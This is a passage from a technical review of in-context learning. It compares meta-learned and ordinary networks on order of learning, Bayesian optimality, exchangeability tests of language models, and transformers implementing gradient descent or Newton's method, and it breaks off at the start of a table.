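TabPFN is a transformer trained on a large number of synthetic tables, and it can predict missing entries in a new table without changing its weights. In *From Tables to Signals*, Zheng, Gordon and colleagues (2025) gave it points from sine waves as a table with columns for $x$ and $y$. TabPFN could reproduce only slow waves from a few points, but it could reproduce faster and faster ones as the number of points grew. This held for both versions tested, v2 and v2.5.

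For comparison, Zheng and colleagues trained ordinary networks with one, three and five hidden layers. Extra points barely changed which waves these networks could fit after a given amount of training, but longer training let them fit faster waves too. The ordinary networks thus progressed from slow waves to fast ones as training continued, while TabPFN did so as the context grew.

Some of TabPFN's progression is unavoidable, because without other information about a wave, any method needs at least two evenly spaced points per cycle to identify it. But 256 points are enough in principle for any wave with up to 128 cycles, far more than the waves in these tests had, and TabPFN's response to fast waves kept improving as the number of points rose from 256 to 8,192. TabPFN therefore seems to be biased toward slow waves beyond what the sampling limit explains.

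This differs from the concurrent learning of the LSTMs but may not contradict it. Each test curve was a single wave, so the experiment shows which curves TabPFN can learn from a given number of points, but not whether it would learn the slow part of a mixed curve before the fast part. Zheng and colleagues also leave open how the preference arises from the synthetic training tables. If smooth relationships are more common than jagged ones in those tables, the preference could have the same origin as that of the transformers trained on unbalanced curves, but nobody has shown this for TabPFN.

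A theoretical result suggests something similar. *Provable Low-Frequency Bias of In-Context Learning of Representations* (2025) proves that as the context grows, a pretrained transformer's hidden representations (its internal activations) settle into a form dominated by low frequencies. The proof makes assumptions about the transformer's attention patterns and the process that generated the data, and it does not show that training would produce such patterns. The result is also about activations, which may not reveal the order in which predictions improve.

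### Language models

Nobody designs a language model's outer loop to contain balanced sets of waves or matrices. Researchers also haven't agreed on what the parts of an ordinary text task are, so most tests have used numbers or simple artificial rules.

Liu, Boullé and colleagues (2024) report the most detailed trajectories in *Density estimation with LLMs*. They gave the 13-billion-parameter language model LLaMA-2 a list of up to 200 two-digit numbers drawn at random from a hidden distribution, with no instructions. At each point in the list, they recorded the model's probabilities for every possible next number, which amount to its current estimate of the distribution. They then calculated the distances between successive estimates and plotted the estimates as a path in two dimensions, which preserved about 90% of the variation in distance.

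With no data, the model gave all numbers similar probabilities. When the numbers came from a flat distribution over a fairly wide range, the model's estimate first moved quickly towards that distribution, then stayed for a while near the bell curve that best resembled it, and only slowly acquired its flat top and sharp edges. This is a kind of staggered learning, because the model learned roughly where the numbers lay before it learned the distribution's shape. The estimate spent less time near the bell curves when the distribution was narrow. Estimates from Gemma and Mistral, two other families of language models, followed similar paths.

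Liu and colleagues found the same lingering in kernel density estimation, a standard statistical method that places a small bump on each data point and adds the bumps together. The lingering therefore does not mean that the models were learning by something like gradient descent. Adding many bumps tends to produce a bell shape whatever the data, and the edges become sharp only when there are enough points to use narrow bumps. Liu and colleagues also think that bell curves probably dominate the numerical data in the models' training text, which would also help explain why the models produce them first.

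Akata, Voudouris and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Function Learning in Large Language Models*, gave Qwen-3 models with 8 to 32 billion parameters between 0 and 49 points from random functions whose smoothness they controlled. The models' errors fell faster on smooth functions. However, smooth functions are easier for any method, because nearby points give more information about one another, so this result does not show the order in which a model learns the parts of a single function.

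Akata and colleagues also checked which smoothness assumption made the models' predictions most likely. The roughest assumption fitted best, which seems to contradict a preference for slow waves. But they found the same pattern when they tested an ideal statistical learner that assumed smooth functions. Rough functions are harder to predict, so assuming them makes a wider range of answers plausible, and almost any prediction fits. After a correction for this effect, smoother assumptions fitted better in some cases. The study therefore leaves it unclear whether language models favour smooth functions.

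In *In-Context Occam's Razor*, Deora, Vasudeva and colleagues (2025) tested whether models choose simple rules over complex ones. They trained transformers on simple random sequences, in which the probabilities for the next symbol depended only on the last symbol, and complex ones, in which they depended on the last three. A complex process can imitate a simple one perfectly, so the transformers could have used the complex rule every time. Instead, on new simple sequences, they relied on how often each symbol followed the last one, and they used longer patterns only for the complex sequences. Deora and colleagues also gave GPT-4 strings of bits with labels that fitted both of two rules, copying the first bit and taking the majority of the second, fourth and fifth. GPT-4 consistently followed the copying rule.

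These experiments show which rule a model uses when more than one would fit the examples. They do not show whether a model learning a complex rule starts with a simple approximation and improves it later, as an ordinary network often does. To find out, one would have to test the model's predictions after each example from a complex task and see whether the early ones matched the simple approximation.

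In-context and in-weight learning also respond differently to the order of examples. According to *The dynamic interplay between in-context and in-weight learning* (2024), both meta-trained networks and language models learn better in context when related examples are grouped in blocks. In-weight learning works better when the examples are mixed. Gradient descent on one block changes weights needed for earlier blocks, so the network forgets what it learned from them. In-context learning avoids this because the earlier examples remain available in the network's activations.

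## Why does meta-training change the order?

The outer loop lowers a network's average loss over many tasks. The network reaches the lowest possible average by considering every task that could have produced the data so far, with more weight on tasks that were common in training. A learner that works this way still learns the parts of a task in some order, but the order depends on the training tasks and on what can be inferred from the data so far, rather than on how quickly gradient descent could build each part.

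### Average loss and Bayes' rule

Ortega and colleagues give a short argument for this. Suppose that the outer loop draws a task $\theta$ with probability $P(\theta)$, and that the task produces a sequence of observations $x$ with probability $P(x \mid \theta)$. The network assigns the sequence a probability $\pi(x)$, and its log loss is $-\log \pi(x)$, which is large when that probability was low. The average loss is

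$$\sum_\theta P(\theta) \sum_x P(x \mid \theta)\,[-\log \pi(x)] = -\sum_x P(x) \log \pi(x)$$

where $P(x) = \sum_\theta P(\theta) P(x \mid \theta)$ is the overall frequency of the sequence in training, whichever task it came from. The right-hand side equals a constant plus the Kullback–Leibler divergence between $P$ and $\pi$, a measure of difference that is zero only when two distributions match. The loss is therefore lowest when $\pi(x) = P(x)$ for every sequence. For a network that predicts one step at a time, this means

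$$\pi^*(x_t \mid x_{<t}) = \sum_\theta P(\theta \mid x_{<t})\, P(x_t \mid \theta, x_{<t})$$

where $x_{<t}$ stands for the observations so far. The formula averages the predictions that would be right for each task, weighted by the task's posterior probability, which is its probability given those observations. Bayes' rule gives the posterior: multiply each task's prior by the probability that the task would have produced the data, then rescale so that the results add up to one. A predictor that reaches this minimum is Bayes-optimal for the prior. If the loss is squared error, as in Rabinowitz's regression tasks, the best prediction is the posterior mean, the average answer under the same weights.

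The network can learn to match Bayes' rule from the frequencies in its training data, without having the rule programmed in. In the coin example, where every bias is equally likely, two-thirds of the training episodes that begin with a head continue with another head, because coins biased towards heads produce more of those episodes. A network that learns how often a first head is followed by another will therefore give a second head a probability of 2/3, as the counting rule does.

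The prior also limits the extra log loss from having to learn a task. When the number of possible tasks is finite, $\pi^*(x)$ is at least $P(\theta)P(x \mid \theta)$ for any task $\theta$. The ideal predictor's total log loss is therefore at most $\log \frac{1}{P(\theta)}$ higher than that of a predictor that knew the task from the start. Over a whole episode, the extra loss is at most one bit for a task that makes up half of training and about ten bits for one that makes up a thousandth.

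The argument applies to the best possible network, and a real one may fall short. Its memory may be too small to hold what the predictions require, or training may stop before reaching the minimum. Training also has little or no direct effect on how the network responds to histories that rarely or never occur during training, including sequences longer than the training episodes.

### Why all the modes advance together

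For linear regression, we can work out the order of learning exactly. Suppose that each input is a list of $N$ numbers with no preferred direction, that the answers $y = Wx$ contain no noise, and that the outer loop draws every entry of $W$ independently from the same bell curve centred on zero. Rabinowitz used almost this setting, with a little noise, and gives the formula for the posterior mean. As the noise goes to zero, the formula becomes

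$$\hat{W}_t = W P_t$$

for $t$ up to $N$, where $P_t$ is the projection onto the inputs seen so far. It keeps the part of any new input that is a combination of those inputs and removes the part at right angles to all of them. The learner knows exactly how the task responds to the first part. It knows nothing about the second, because the prior treats perpendicular directions as unrelated, so its best guess there is zero.

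To see how much of each mode the learner has acquired, we can put this matrix into the earlier measure of progress. Since $u_k^\top W = s_k v_k^\top$,

$$q_k(t) = \frac{u_k^\top W P_t v_k}{s_k} = v_k^\top P_t v_k$$

The strength $s_k$ cancels. Progress on a mode depends only on how much of its input pattern $v_k$ lies within the directions seen so far. Random inputs favour no direction, and the values of $v_k^\top P_t v_k$ for $N$ perpendicular patterns always add up to $t$, so the average for each is

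$$\mathbb{E}[q_k(t)] = \frac{t}{N}$$

In five dimensions, each mode stands at 40% on average after two observations and at 100% after five, whether it is strong or weak.

In the earlier task with modes of strength 3 and 1, what the learner acquires first in an episode depends on the first input. If that input is (1, 0), the answer is (2, 1), and the posterior mean has exactly half of each mode. If it is (1, 1), the learner acquires the whole strong mode and none of the weak one, and if it is (1, −1), the reverse. In a larger task with five dimensions, progress on a given mode after two observations averages 40% across episodes, with a standard deviation of about 26 percentage points. Some modes get ahead by chance in each episode, and strong modes are no more likely to do so than weak ones.

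The cancellation depends on the balanced prior. Suppose instead that a task consists of two unknown numbers, and that each observation measures both with noise of variance 1. If a number has prior variance $p$ around zero, its posterior mean after $t$ observations is on average a fraction $tp/(tp+1)$ of its true value. For a number whose typical size in the training tasks is 2 ($p = 4$), this fraction is 80% after one observation and 94% after four. For one whose typical size is 0.5 ($p = 0.25$), it is 20% after one and 50% after four. The learner therefore learns components faster if they were usually large in training, regardless of their size in the present task. This explains why Panwar and colleagues could make transformers favour either low or high frequencies by changing the training tasks.

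For curves, Rabinowitz approximated the ideal learner with a table of about a million functions, covering 16 phases for each of the five waves. The posterior mean learned all the waves at the same time. In the reward task, success in one context carried no information about the others, so succeeding at the green light should not make an ideal learner worse at the red one.

### Steps and observations

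A serious objection to this comparison is that the staggered curves show how optimisation proceeds when data are plentiful, while the concurrent curves show how knowledge grows when data are scarce. Rabinowitz's ordinary learners received new data at every step. Five noise-free examples are enough to determine a five-dimensional linear task, so the data determined the answer almost at once, and the network spent the rest of its training adjusting its weights towards it. The meta-learner could already compute a good answer from whatever it had seen, but had not yet seen enough examples to determine the task.

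Concurrent learning does not require an outer loop. Least squares, the standard statistical method for fitting a linear rule, finds the matrix with the smallest squared error. When several matrices fit the $t$ examples perfectly, the smallest least-squares solution is $W P_t$, which also recovers each mode to the fraction $t/N$ on average. Deora and colleagues note that least squares is Bayes-optimal for a bell-curve prior. A single-layer linear network trained from zero weights until it fits the $t$ examples reaches the same matrix. In the reward task, a table of successes for each context and action would also avoid interference.

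Much of the original claim still holds in a narrower form. An ordinary network stopped early in training makes different errors from a meta-learner given a short prompt, even when their losses are equal. Rabinowitz's controls also show that an LSTM can learn in stages or concurrently, depending on whether it was trained on one task or many. But the experiments do not show that meta-learners would differ from ordinary learners that had the same few examples and unlimited time to fit them.

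On curves, a meta-learner and an ordinary network would probably still differ even if the ordinary network were trained to convergence. When a deep network is trained on a few points, its bias towards slow waves probably affects how it fills the gaps between them. That bias comes from the network's design and from gradient descent, whereas a meta-learner's bias comes from its training tasks. Zheng and colleagues' comparison with TabPFN does not settle this, because they measured their ordinary networks after set amounts of training, not necessarily at convergence.

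The outer loop helps most clearly when tasks share a structure that a single task does not reveal. Magen and Vardi (2025), in *Transformers are almost optimal metalearners for linear classification*, studied tasks in which a learner must separate two clouds of points in $d$ dimensions. The clouds have opposite centres, and across all tasks these centres lie in the same $k$-dimensional subspace. Magen and Vardi proved that a simplified transformer trained by gradient descent on enough such tasks needs roughly $k/R^4$ examples to learn a new task, where $R$ is the distance of each centre from the midpoint. Any method that uses only data from the new task needs at least on the order of $d/R^4$. With 1,000 dimensions and a shared subspace of 10, the number of examples needed differs by a factor of about 100, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

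The transformer in the proof predicts the label of a new point $x$ from the sign of

$$\left(\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} y_i x_i\right)^{\top} A\, x$$

where the $M$ examples $x_i$ have labels $y_i$ of +1 or −1, and $A$ is the matrix set by the outer loop. The average in brackets is a rough estimate of one cloud's centre. The matrix can improve on it by giving more weight to directions in the shared subspace than to the others, which contain only noise. Even a learner that knew the subspace in advance would need on the order of $k/R^4$ examples, so the transformer is close to the best possible. The result concerns the number of examples needed for good accuracy, and says nothing about the order in which the parts improve.

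### Comparing networks with ideal learners

Mikulik and colleagues tested whether real networks come close to the Bayesian ideal. They chose tasks with known optimal solutions: ten in which an LSTM had to predict the next observation, and four bandit tasks, in which it had to choose repeatedly between two options with unknown rewards. Episodes lasted 20 steps. For prediction, they gave the network and the ideal learner the same observations and measured the difference as

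$$d = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\sum_{t=1}^{T} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\!\left(\pi_t^{\mathrm{Opt}} \,\|\, \pi_t^{\mathrm{RNN}}\right)$$

This measure sums the divergence between the two sets of predicted probabilities over the $T$ steps of an episode, then averages that sum over $K = 500$ episodes. For bandit tasks, they compared total rewards instead, because several policies can be equally good.

Both differences were very small for the trained networks. Ten separately trained networks differed early in the outer loop but converged on the same behaviour. Before converging, they improved at some parts of the episode before others. The outer loop is ordinary gradient descent, so it can learn in stages even when the inner loop it produces does not.

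Two systems can give the same outputs but arrive at them differently, so Mikulik and colleagues also compared internal states. They fed the LSTM and the ideal learner the same inputs, then trained a small network to translate the LSTM's states into the ideal learner's. Next, they applied the ideal learner's output function to the translated states. If this gives the LSTM's outputs, the ideal learner can simulate the LSTM. They repeated the test in the other direction. If both simulations work, the two systems are computationally equivalent.

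The ideal learners simulated the LSTMs very well, but the LSTMs did not always simulate the ideal learners accurately. This is probably because several LSTM states can map to the same count, and that count cannot be mapped back to several different states.

The match between states is weaker evidence than the match between outputs, because it was often no better for trained networks than for untrained ones. Mikulik and colleagues discuss this problem for the bandit tasks. Even an untrained network's states tend to record every flip, so a flexible translator can recover the counts from them. The outputs become accurate only with training. Mikulik and colleagues tested tasks simple enough to have a known optimal solution, and networks that could reach it. They leave open what happens when either condition fails.

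Zhang and Xing (2026), in *Bayesian Optimality of In-Context Learning with Selective State Spaces*, extend the theory to tasks in which a hidden quantity changes over time and the network receives only noisy readings of it. They study a simplified version of designs such as Mamba, which update a compact state in a way that depends on the input. They prove that if the design is flexible enough and training finds the best possible weights, the predictions approach the Bayes-optimal ones as the context grows. When the noise persists from one reading to the next, this learner also beats any method that treats the noise as independent, by a factor that grows without limit as the noise becomes more persistent. The proof assumes successful training, so it cannot explain why training would succeed.

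Two learners can also make the same average prediction after inferring different things. Suppose that $y = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$, and the only example has inputs (1, 1) and answer 1. A learner with a bell-curve prior will estimate both weights at around 0.5. A learner whose prior allows weights of exactly zero may split its probability evenly between two cases, in which one weight is close to 1 and the other is zero. For the input (1, −1), both learners give an average prediction of 0, but the second puts most of its probability on answers near 1 or −1.

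Aswadi, Ma and Wei (2026), in *What does a Bayes-filtered transformer believe?*, use this example to argue for a different test. They sample many continuations of a prompt from a trained transformer, feeding its own outputs back in, and estimate the task from each completed sequence. The distribution of these estimates approximates the transformer's posterior, or its prior if the prompt is empty. A transformer trained on coins with uniformly distributed biases reproduced the uniform prior and, after 5 ones and 27 zeros, the correct posterior. Transformers trained on a few regression tasks, mixtures of symbols or Markov chains (random sequences in which each symbol depends on the last) also matched the ideal posterior on prompts from their training tasks. On a regression prompt from outside training, the estimates matched neither of the two ideal learners that Aswadi and colleagues tried.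 They could not tell whether the transformer is not Bayesian there or the method stops being valid.

### How a Bayesian learner can start with simple rules

An ideal learner can also prefer simple rules without anyone building in that preference. Deora and colleagues derive this for the one-symbol and three-symbol rules on which they trained their transformers. With $V$ possible symbols, a rule that uses the last $s$ symbols has $V^s(V-1)$ free probabilities. For a long sequence $X$ of $T$ symbols, the probability that a Bayesian learner gives to the data under rules of that length is approximately

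$$\log p(X \mid s) \approx \log \hat{p}_s(X) - \frac{V^s(V-1)}{2}\log T$$

The first term measures how well the best rule of length $s$ fits the sequence, and the second is a penalty for complexity. The penalty arises because a complex family of rules can produce many more kinds of sequence, so it assigns less probability to each. When a simple rule produced the data, the simple and complex families fit almost equally well, and the simple one scores higher because its penalty is smaller. Statisticians call this effect the Bayesian Occam's razor.

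When a complex rule produced the data, its better fit adds to the evidence with every symbol, while the penalty grows only with the logarithm of the length, so the learner eventually favours the complex rule. Suppose the alphabet has three symbols, and using the last three symbols instead of only the last one to predict the next improves the log probability by 0.5 per symbol. The extra penalty is $24 \log T$, so by this approximation the learner would favour the simple rule for roughly the first 270 symbols and then switch. A Bayesian learner can thus learn in stages, as a deep linear network does, but it starts with the simple rule because it does not yet have enough evidence for the complex one.

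Deora and colleagues found the same preference in regression. They trained transformers on a mixture of tasks in which either all the inputs mattered or only the first half did. If only the first five of ten inputs matter, both kinds of rule can fit five to nine examples perfectly. The transformers' predictions were closer to those of the simpler rule.

The preference for simple rules disappeared when the outer loop contained only complex tasks. Transformers trained only on sequences with three-symbol rules kept using three-symbol statistics, even when a one-symbol rule had produced the prompt. A simplicity bias that came from the transformer design should have appeared here too. The result fits the Bayesian account, in which a learner prefers simple rules only if it learned in training to treat them as a separate possibility.

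### Are language models Bayesian?

A language model's training tasks are whatever produced its text, so nobody can write down its prior and compute the ideal predictions. But researchers can test for properties that hold for every Bayesian learner that treats its data as independent draws from one unknown source, whatever its prior.

One is exchangeability, meaning that reordering a sequence does not change its probability. The counting rule for coins has this property. For example, it gives heads-heads-tails a probability of $\frac12 \times \frac23 \times \frac14 = \frac1{12}$, and tails-heads-heads a probability of $\frac12 \times \frac13 \times \frac12$, which is also $\frac1{12}$. A theorem by the statistician Bruno de Finetti shows the converse, that any predictor that is exchangeable over sequences of unlimited length is equivalent to Bayesian inference with some prior.

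Exchangeability implies a second property, the martingale property. If a model generates some further data from its own predictions, its prediction should stay the same on average. After 7 heads in 10 flips, the counting rule gives heads a probability of 2/3. If it generates another flip, this will be heads two-thirds of the time, which raises the prediction to 9/13, and tails one-third of the time, which lowers it to 8/13. The average is

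$$\frac23 \times \frac{9}{13} + \frac13 \times \frac{8}{13} = \frac23$$

A learner's predictions should not shift systematically when it conditions on its own outputs, because those outputs contain no new information about the coin. If they do shift, the model cannot be exchangeable. A model that passes this test may still not be Bayesian.

*Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* (Falck, Wang and Holmes, 2024) applied the test to language models including Llama 2, Mistral and several versions of GPT up to GPT-4. The researchers gave each model 50 coin flips, had it generate more, and compared the results with those of an ideal learner. Most models passed when they generated 25 flips, although GPT-4 failed for two of the three coins. Failures were more common with 100 flips. On numbers drawn from a bell curve, every model except GPT-3.5 clearly failed the main test, and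 GPT-3.5 departed from the ideal learner in other settings. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 also failed on short text records of symptoms and diagnoses.

Falck and colleagues concluded that in-context learning in these models is not Bayesian. In their example, a company has drug trial results for 50 of 100 patients and uses a language model to fill in the rest. If the model's predictions drift as it generates patients, the estimated effect of the drug may depend on which patient it fills in first. GPT-3.5 was also overconfident when it had seen few coin flips, and as the number of flips grew, both GPT-3.5's and Llama 2's uncertainty shrank more slowly than an ideal learner's would.

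The failures on long sequences are weaker evidence about how the models learn from a prompt. Falck and colleagues point out that even a rare lapse becomes likely over many steps. If a model departs from Bayesian prediction at 1% of steps, the chance of at least one departure in 100 steps is 63%. So they concentrated on shorter sequences, where the failures on bell-curve data are harder to dismiss.

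Sensitivity to order can also be justified. In ordinary text, recent sentences are usually more useful for predicting the next one than distant sentences are, and lists often follow a trend. A model whose prior comes from such text might reasonably predict coin flips as if the odds of heads could change over time. It would then fail both tests while still following Bayes' rule for its own prior. Ortega and colleagues' argument does not require exchangeable data. The tests can rule out only that a model treats the examples in its prompt as independent draws from one source.

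*LLMs are Bayesian, In Expectation, Not in Realization* (2025) distinguishes exact from approximate agreement with Bayesian prediction. A model whose predictions violate exchangeability cannot be exactly Bayesian on exchangeable data, but its total log loss over a sequence can still be close to the minimum if its probabilities stay close to the ideal ones at each step. Because language models' outputs depend on the position of each token, *Variational Uncertainty Decomposition for In-Context Learning* (2025) tries to make those outputs less sensitive to order so that Bayesian methods for measuring uncertainty can apply.

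Other researchers have adapted the martingale property to situations without a known source of data. *Martingale Score* (2025) measures whether a language model's initial opinion predicts how that opinion will change as the model reasons. A Bayesian reasoner's initial opinion should not predict the change, because it should already account for anything predictable. If a model that starts out in favour of a claim tends to become more confident in it, it is entrenching its belief. *From Drift to Coherence* (2026) defines the property for a model's successive answers to a question, without assuming that their order doesn't matter.

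Two studies of coin flips seem to disagree about how well language models update on evidence. *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian* (2025) found that the models often start with a biased prior and tend to disregard being told the coin's bias, but update as Bayes' rule requires once they see flips. It attributes most of the remaining errors to poor priors. *BayesBench* (2026) gave models 100 flips, one per turn, from coins with biases of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75. The models' predictions usually moved in the right direction, more clearly in larger models, but by the wrong amount.

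The two findings may be compatible, because *BayesBench* compares the models with an ideal learner whose prior is uniform. After a first head, that learner's predicted probability of heads rises from 0.50 to 0.67. A learner whose prior was equivalent to having seen ten heads and ten tails would move only to 0.52, and would look far too cautious even though it followed Bayes' rule exactly. The influence of a prior fades as data accumulate. After 75 heads in 100 flips, the two learners would predict 0.75 and 0.71. A model that was still far from both would have a problem with its updates, not just its prior.

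## Is in-context learning gradient descent carried out inside the network?

The outer loop can produce almost any inner loop, including gradient descent. A network could use its activations to hold a small model of the current task, measure that model's errors on the examples in the prompt, and correct it step by step, without changing its own weights. If in-context learning works this way, meta-learned and ordinary learners share an algorithm and may differ less than they appear to.

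Von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, proposed the general hypothesis that transformers learn in context by carrying out gradient descent internally. This can be read in three ways. The weakest version is that some setting of a transformer's weights would make it carry out gradient descent, which a mathematical construction can prove. A stronger version is that training small transformers on simple tasks produces such weights, which experiments are needed to establish. The strongest is that large language models trained on ordinary text learn from their prompts in this way, which experiments on toy tasks cannot establish.

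### One gradient step in one attention layer

Suppose that a prompt contains $N$ examples of a linear task, each with an input $x_i$ and an answer $y_i$, followed by a new input $x$. An ordinary learner would fit the model $\hat{y} = Wx$ by reducing its average squared error on the examples, halved for convenience:

$$L(W) = \frac{1}{2N}\left(\|y_1 - Wx_1\|^2 + \dots + \|y_N - Wx_N\|^2\right)$$

If $W$ starts at zero, one step of gradient descent with step size $\eta$ turns it into $W_1 = \frac{\eta}{N}\sum_i y_i x_i^\top$. The prediction for the new input is then

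$$W_1 x = \frac{\eta}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} y_i\,(x_i^\top x)$$

A linear attention layer can compute this sum exactly. The product $x_i^\top x$ is a score that compares the new input with a stored one, and the sum adds up the stored answers weighted by their scores. The layer computes this if each token holds both $x_i$ and $y_i$, the key and query matrices pick out the input, and the value matrix picks out the answer. Linear attention uses the scores directly, whereas standard attention first converts them to positive weights with the softmax function.

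More layers can take more gradient steps. The layer performs the same calculation for every token, so it can also replace each answer $y_i$ with the residual $y_i - W_1x_i$, which is the current model's error. The next layer computes its gradient step from these residuals. The network updates the data rather than storing $W$ explicitly, and the prediction for the new input builds up in the last token.

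Suppose the task is $y = 2x_1 + x_2$, the examples are (1, 0) → 2 and (0, 1) → 1, and the new input is (1, 1), for which the right answer is 3. With $\eta = 1$, the first layer predicts (2 × 1 + 1 × 1)/2 = 1.5, leaving residuals of 1 and 0.5 on the two examples. The second layer adds 0.75, making 2.25, and the third brings the prediction to 2.625, so each layer halves the remaining error.

*What learning algorithm is in-context learning?* presented a different construction at about the same time. According to von Oswald and colleagues, it needs several layers for a single step of gradient descent, and it is unclear whether training would find those weights. Their construction is simpler but assumes that each input shares a token with its answer, whereas prompts usually present the two one after the other. They show that an additional attention layer can copy each answer into the same token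 as its input.

### What small transformers learn

To test whether training leads to this solution, von Oswald and colleagues trained a single linear attention layer on regression tasks with ten inputs and ten examples, drawing new tasks at every training step. They compared it with one step of gradient descent, using the step size that worked best on average over 10,000 tasks. The two made almost identical predictions. Once corrected for scale, the trained weight matrices also matched the constructed ones, and the average of the two sets of weights performed just as well. On inputs larger than any in training, the trained layer and gradient descent got worse in the same way.

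The narrow range of computations available to a single linear attention layer partly explains this agreement. *One Step of Gradient Descent is Provably the Optimal In-Context Learner* (2023) proves that one gradient step is the best such a layer can do on linear regression. Training therefore found the optimum, which happens to be a gradient step. This does not show that networks that can implement more algorithms would learn gradient descent.

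Deeper networks did in fact choose something better. Transformers with two or five linear attention layers outperformed the same number of ordinary gradient steps. Their behaviour closely matched a variant that von Oswald and colleagues call GD++, in which each layer also transforms the inputs:

$$x_j \leftarrow (I - \gamma XX^\top)\,x_j$$

Here $X$ contains all the example inputs and $\gamma$ is a small number set by the outer loop. The transformation shrinks the inputs most along the directions in which they vary most. Suppose the inputs have variance 4 in one direction and 1 in another, and the transformation shrinks them by 40% and 10% respectively. The variances become 1.44 and 0.81, so their ratio falls from 4 to about 1.8. Gradient descent in the next layer then progresses more evenly across the two directions.

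The match was weaker in networks closer to those in practical use. A single layer with softmax could not match one gradient step on these tasks. When inputs and answers arrived as separate tokens, a two-layer network learned to perform one gradient step instead of two, apparently because its first layer was used for copying. Von Oswald and colleagues expected their findings to explain only a limited part of in-context learning.

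### What the claim predicts about order

Even if a transformer does run gradient descent on a linear model, it need not learn in the same order as an ordinary deep network. Suppose that the inputs are uncorrelated, with variance $\lambda_j$ in direction $j$, and that there are plenty of examples. With small steps, a single-layer linear model that starts at zero will have learned a fraction

$$1 - e^{-\eta\lambda_j t}$$

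of the task in that direction after $t$ steps. If every variance is 1, the fraction is $1 - e^{-\eta t}$ for all modes, however strong or weak they are. Strong modes get ahead in a deep linear network because the weights of successive layers multiply each other, and a single layer has no such product.

The same is true when examples are scarce. After $k$ steps on $N$ noise-free examples of a task with true matrix $W$, the model has reached

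$$\hat{W}_k = W\left[I - \left(I - \tfrac{\eta}{N}S\right)^k\right], \qquad S = \sum_{i=1}^{N} x_i x_i^\top$$

The matrix in square brackets depends only on the inputs, so the strength of a mode cancels out of the measure of progress, as it did for the ideal Bayesian learner. If the inputs favour no direction, all modes advance together on average. Rabinowitz's experiments with strong and weak modes fit either account, so concurrent learning is not evidence against gradient descent inside the network.

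Even if the hypothesis were true, the contrast with ordinary deep networks could survive, because it depends on the depth of the inner model, and the known constructions give that model a single layer. For nonlinear tasks, von Oswald and colleagues propose that the transformer's feedforward layers first convert the inputs into useful features, and that attention then fits a linear model to those features. They tested this on sine waves with random heights and phases. A trained transformer made nearly the same predictions as a network whose features were learned in the outer loop and whose output layer took one gradient step on the new task.

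Inputs with unequal variances provide a better test. With variances of 4 and 1 and $\eta t = 0.5$, gradient descent has learned $1 - e^{-2}$, or 86%, of the task in the first direction and $1 - e^{-0.5}$, or 39%, in the second. Exact least squares recovers 100% of both as soon as the examples determine the answer. With only one example, though, least squares also recovers more in the first direction than in the second, 67% versus 33% on average, because the example probably lies closer to the high-variance direction. The test therefore also needs enough examples to determine the answer.

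It also needs variances that change from task to task. If the first direction had four times the variance in every task, the outer loop could learn to divide that part of the gradient by four, so both directions would advance at the same rate. Multiplying the gradient by a matrix in this way is called preconditioning. *Context Collapse* (Ott, 2025) summarises a proof by Ahn and colleagues that the best one-layer linear transformer takes a preconditioned step, with a matrix that reflects how the inputs vary across the training tasks.

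Ott analyzed a two-layer linear transformer that uses the same weights in both layers, on two-dimensional tasks. When the prompt has fewer than 15 examples, the best matrix only rescales the gradient. With 15 or more, it also rotates the gradient, so unlike in ordinary gradient descent, the optimal step doesn't point in the direction of steepest descent.

### Tests with unequal variances

Fu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression*, ran an experiment that meets these conditions. They trained 12-layer transformers on tasks with 20-dimensional inputs and up to 40 examples. In the unequal version, the inputs had variance 100 in ten directions and variance 1 in the other ten. The directions were chosen at random for each prompt, so no fixed preconditioner can equalise the variances.

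They compared the transformer with gradient descent and with iterative Newton's method, which approximates the inverse of $S$ that least squares requires. It improves an estimate $M_k$ of this inverse by the rule

$$M_{k+1} = 2M_k - M_kSM_k$$

and predicts with the weights that $M_k$ implies. In a direction where $S$ has the value $s$ and $M_k$ the value $m$, the part of the task still to be learned is $e = 1 - sm$. The rule replaces $e$ with $e^2$, so 50% becomes 25%, then about 6%, then 0.4%. Gradient descent only multiplies the missing part by the same number at every step. Newton's method is called second-order because it uses the curvature of the loss (how quickly the slope changes) as well as the slope.

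The difference is large when variances are unequal. Suppose that $S$ has the values 100 and 1 in two directions. The larger value limits the step size of gradient descent, because bigger steps would overshoot. With a step size of 1/100, gradient descent learns the first direction in one step but removes only 1% of the remaining error in the second at each step. It therefore needs about 460 steps to learn 99% of the second direction, while Newton's method, started at $M_0 = S/100^2$, needs 16 steps.

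The transformer's performance closely matched that of 21 Newton iterations, the same number as when all the variances were equal. Gradient descent needed 2,000 steps to converge, more than 12 layers could carry out at one step per layer. To see how the prediction developed, Fu and colleagues trained a separate output layer to read a prediction from each layer. With equal variances, each of the middle layers advanced the prediction by about three Newton iterations, and some layers advanced it as far as hundreds of gradient steps would. The last few layers essentially computed the least-squares answer.

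Fu and colleagues also proved that a transformer with $k + 8$ layers can run $k$ Newton iterations. The trained network cannot be using that construction, which completes only one iteration per layer. Fu and colleagues do not claim that the network uses Newton's method in particular, because BFGS, another method that exploits curvature, matched its progress similarly. *How Well Can Transformers Emulate In-context Newton's Method?* (2024) supports the general finding, since its linear-attention models consistently learned higher-order methods when trained on regression with very unequal variances.

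These results rule out ordinary gradient descent at one step per layer, but not every variant of it. GD++ also corrects for curvature, and Fu and colleagues mention later work by Vladymyrov and colleagues in which a variant of gradient descent reached second-order speed. Whether to call such a method gradient descent is partly a matter of definition. For the order of learning, the important question is whether the low-variance directions still lag behind when the network gives its answer.

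Low-variance directions may well lag behind in the middle of the network. In the example above, Newton's method also learns the high-variance direction first, and after 12 iterations it has learned only about a third of the low-variance one. A transformer with enough layers would finish learning both before producing an output, so the lag would be visible to someone who examined its layers but not to a user.

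Fu and colleagues measured overall error and the similarity between methods, but did not report how much the network had learned in each direction. Overall error is not very sensitive to the low-variance directions. A network that ignored all ten would still remove 99% of the squared error on typical inputs, so the methods differ mainly in the last 1%. Measuring each direction separately, as Rabinowitz did for modes, would answer the question more directly.

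LSTMs, the networks in Rabinowitz's study, behaved differently. Fu and colleagues trained a ten-layer LSTM on the equal-variance tasks and measured how closely its errors resembled those of three methods, on a scale where 1 means the errors were proportional.

| Method | Transformer | LSTM |
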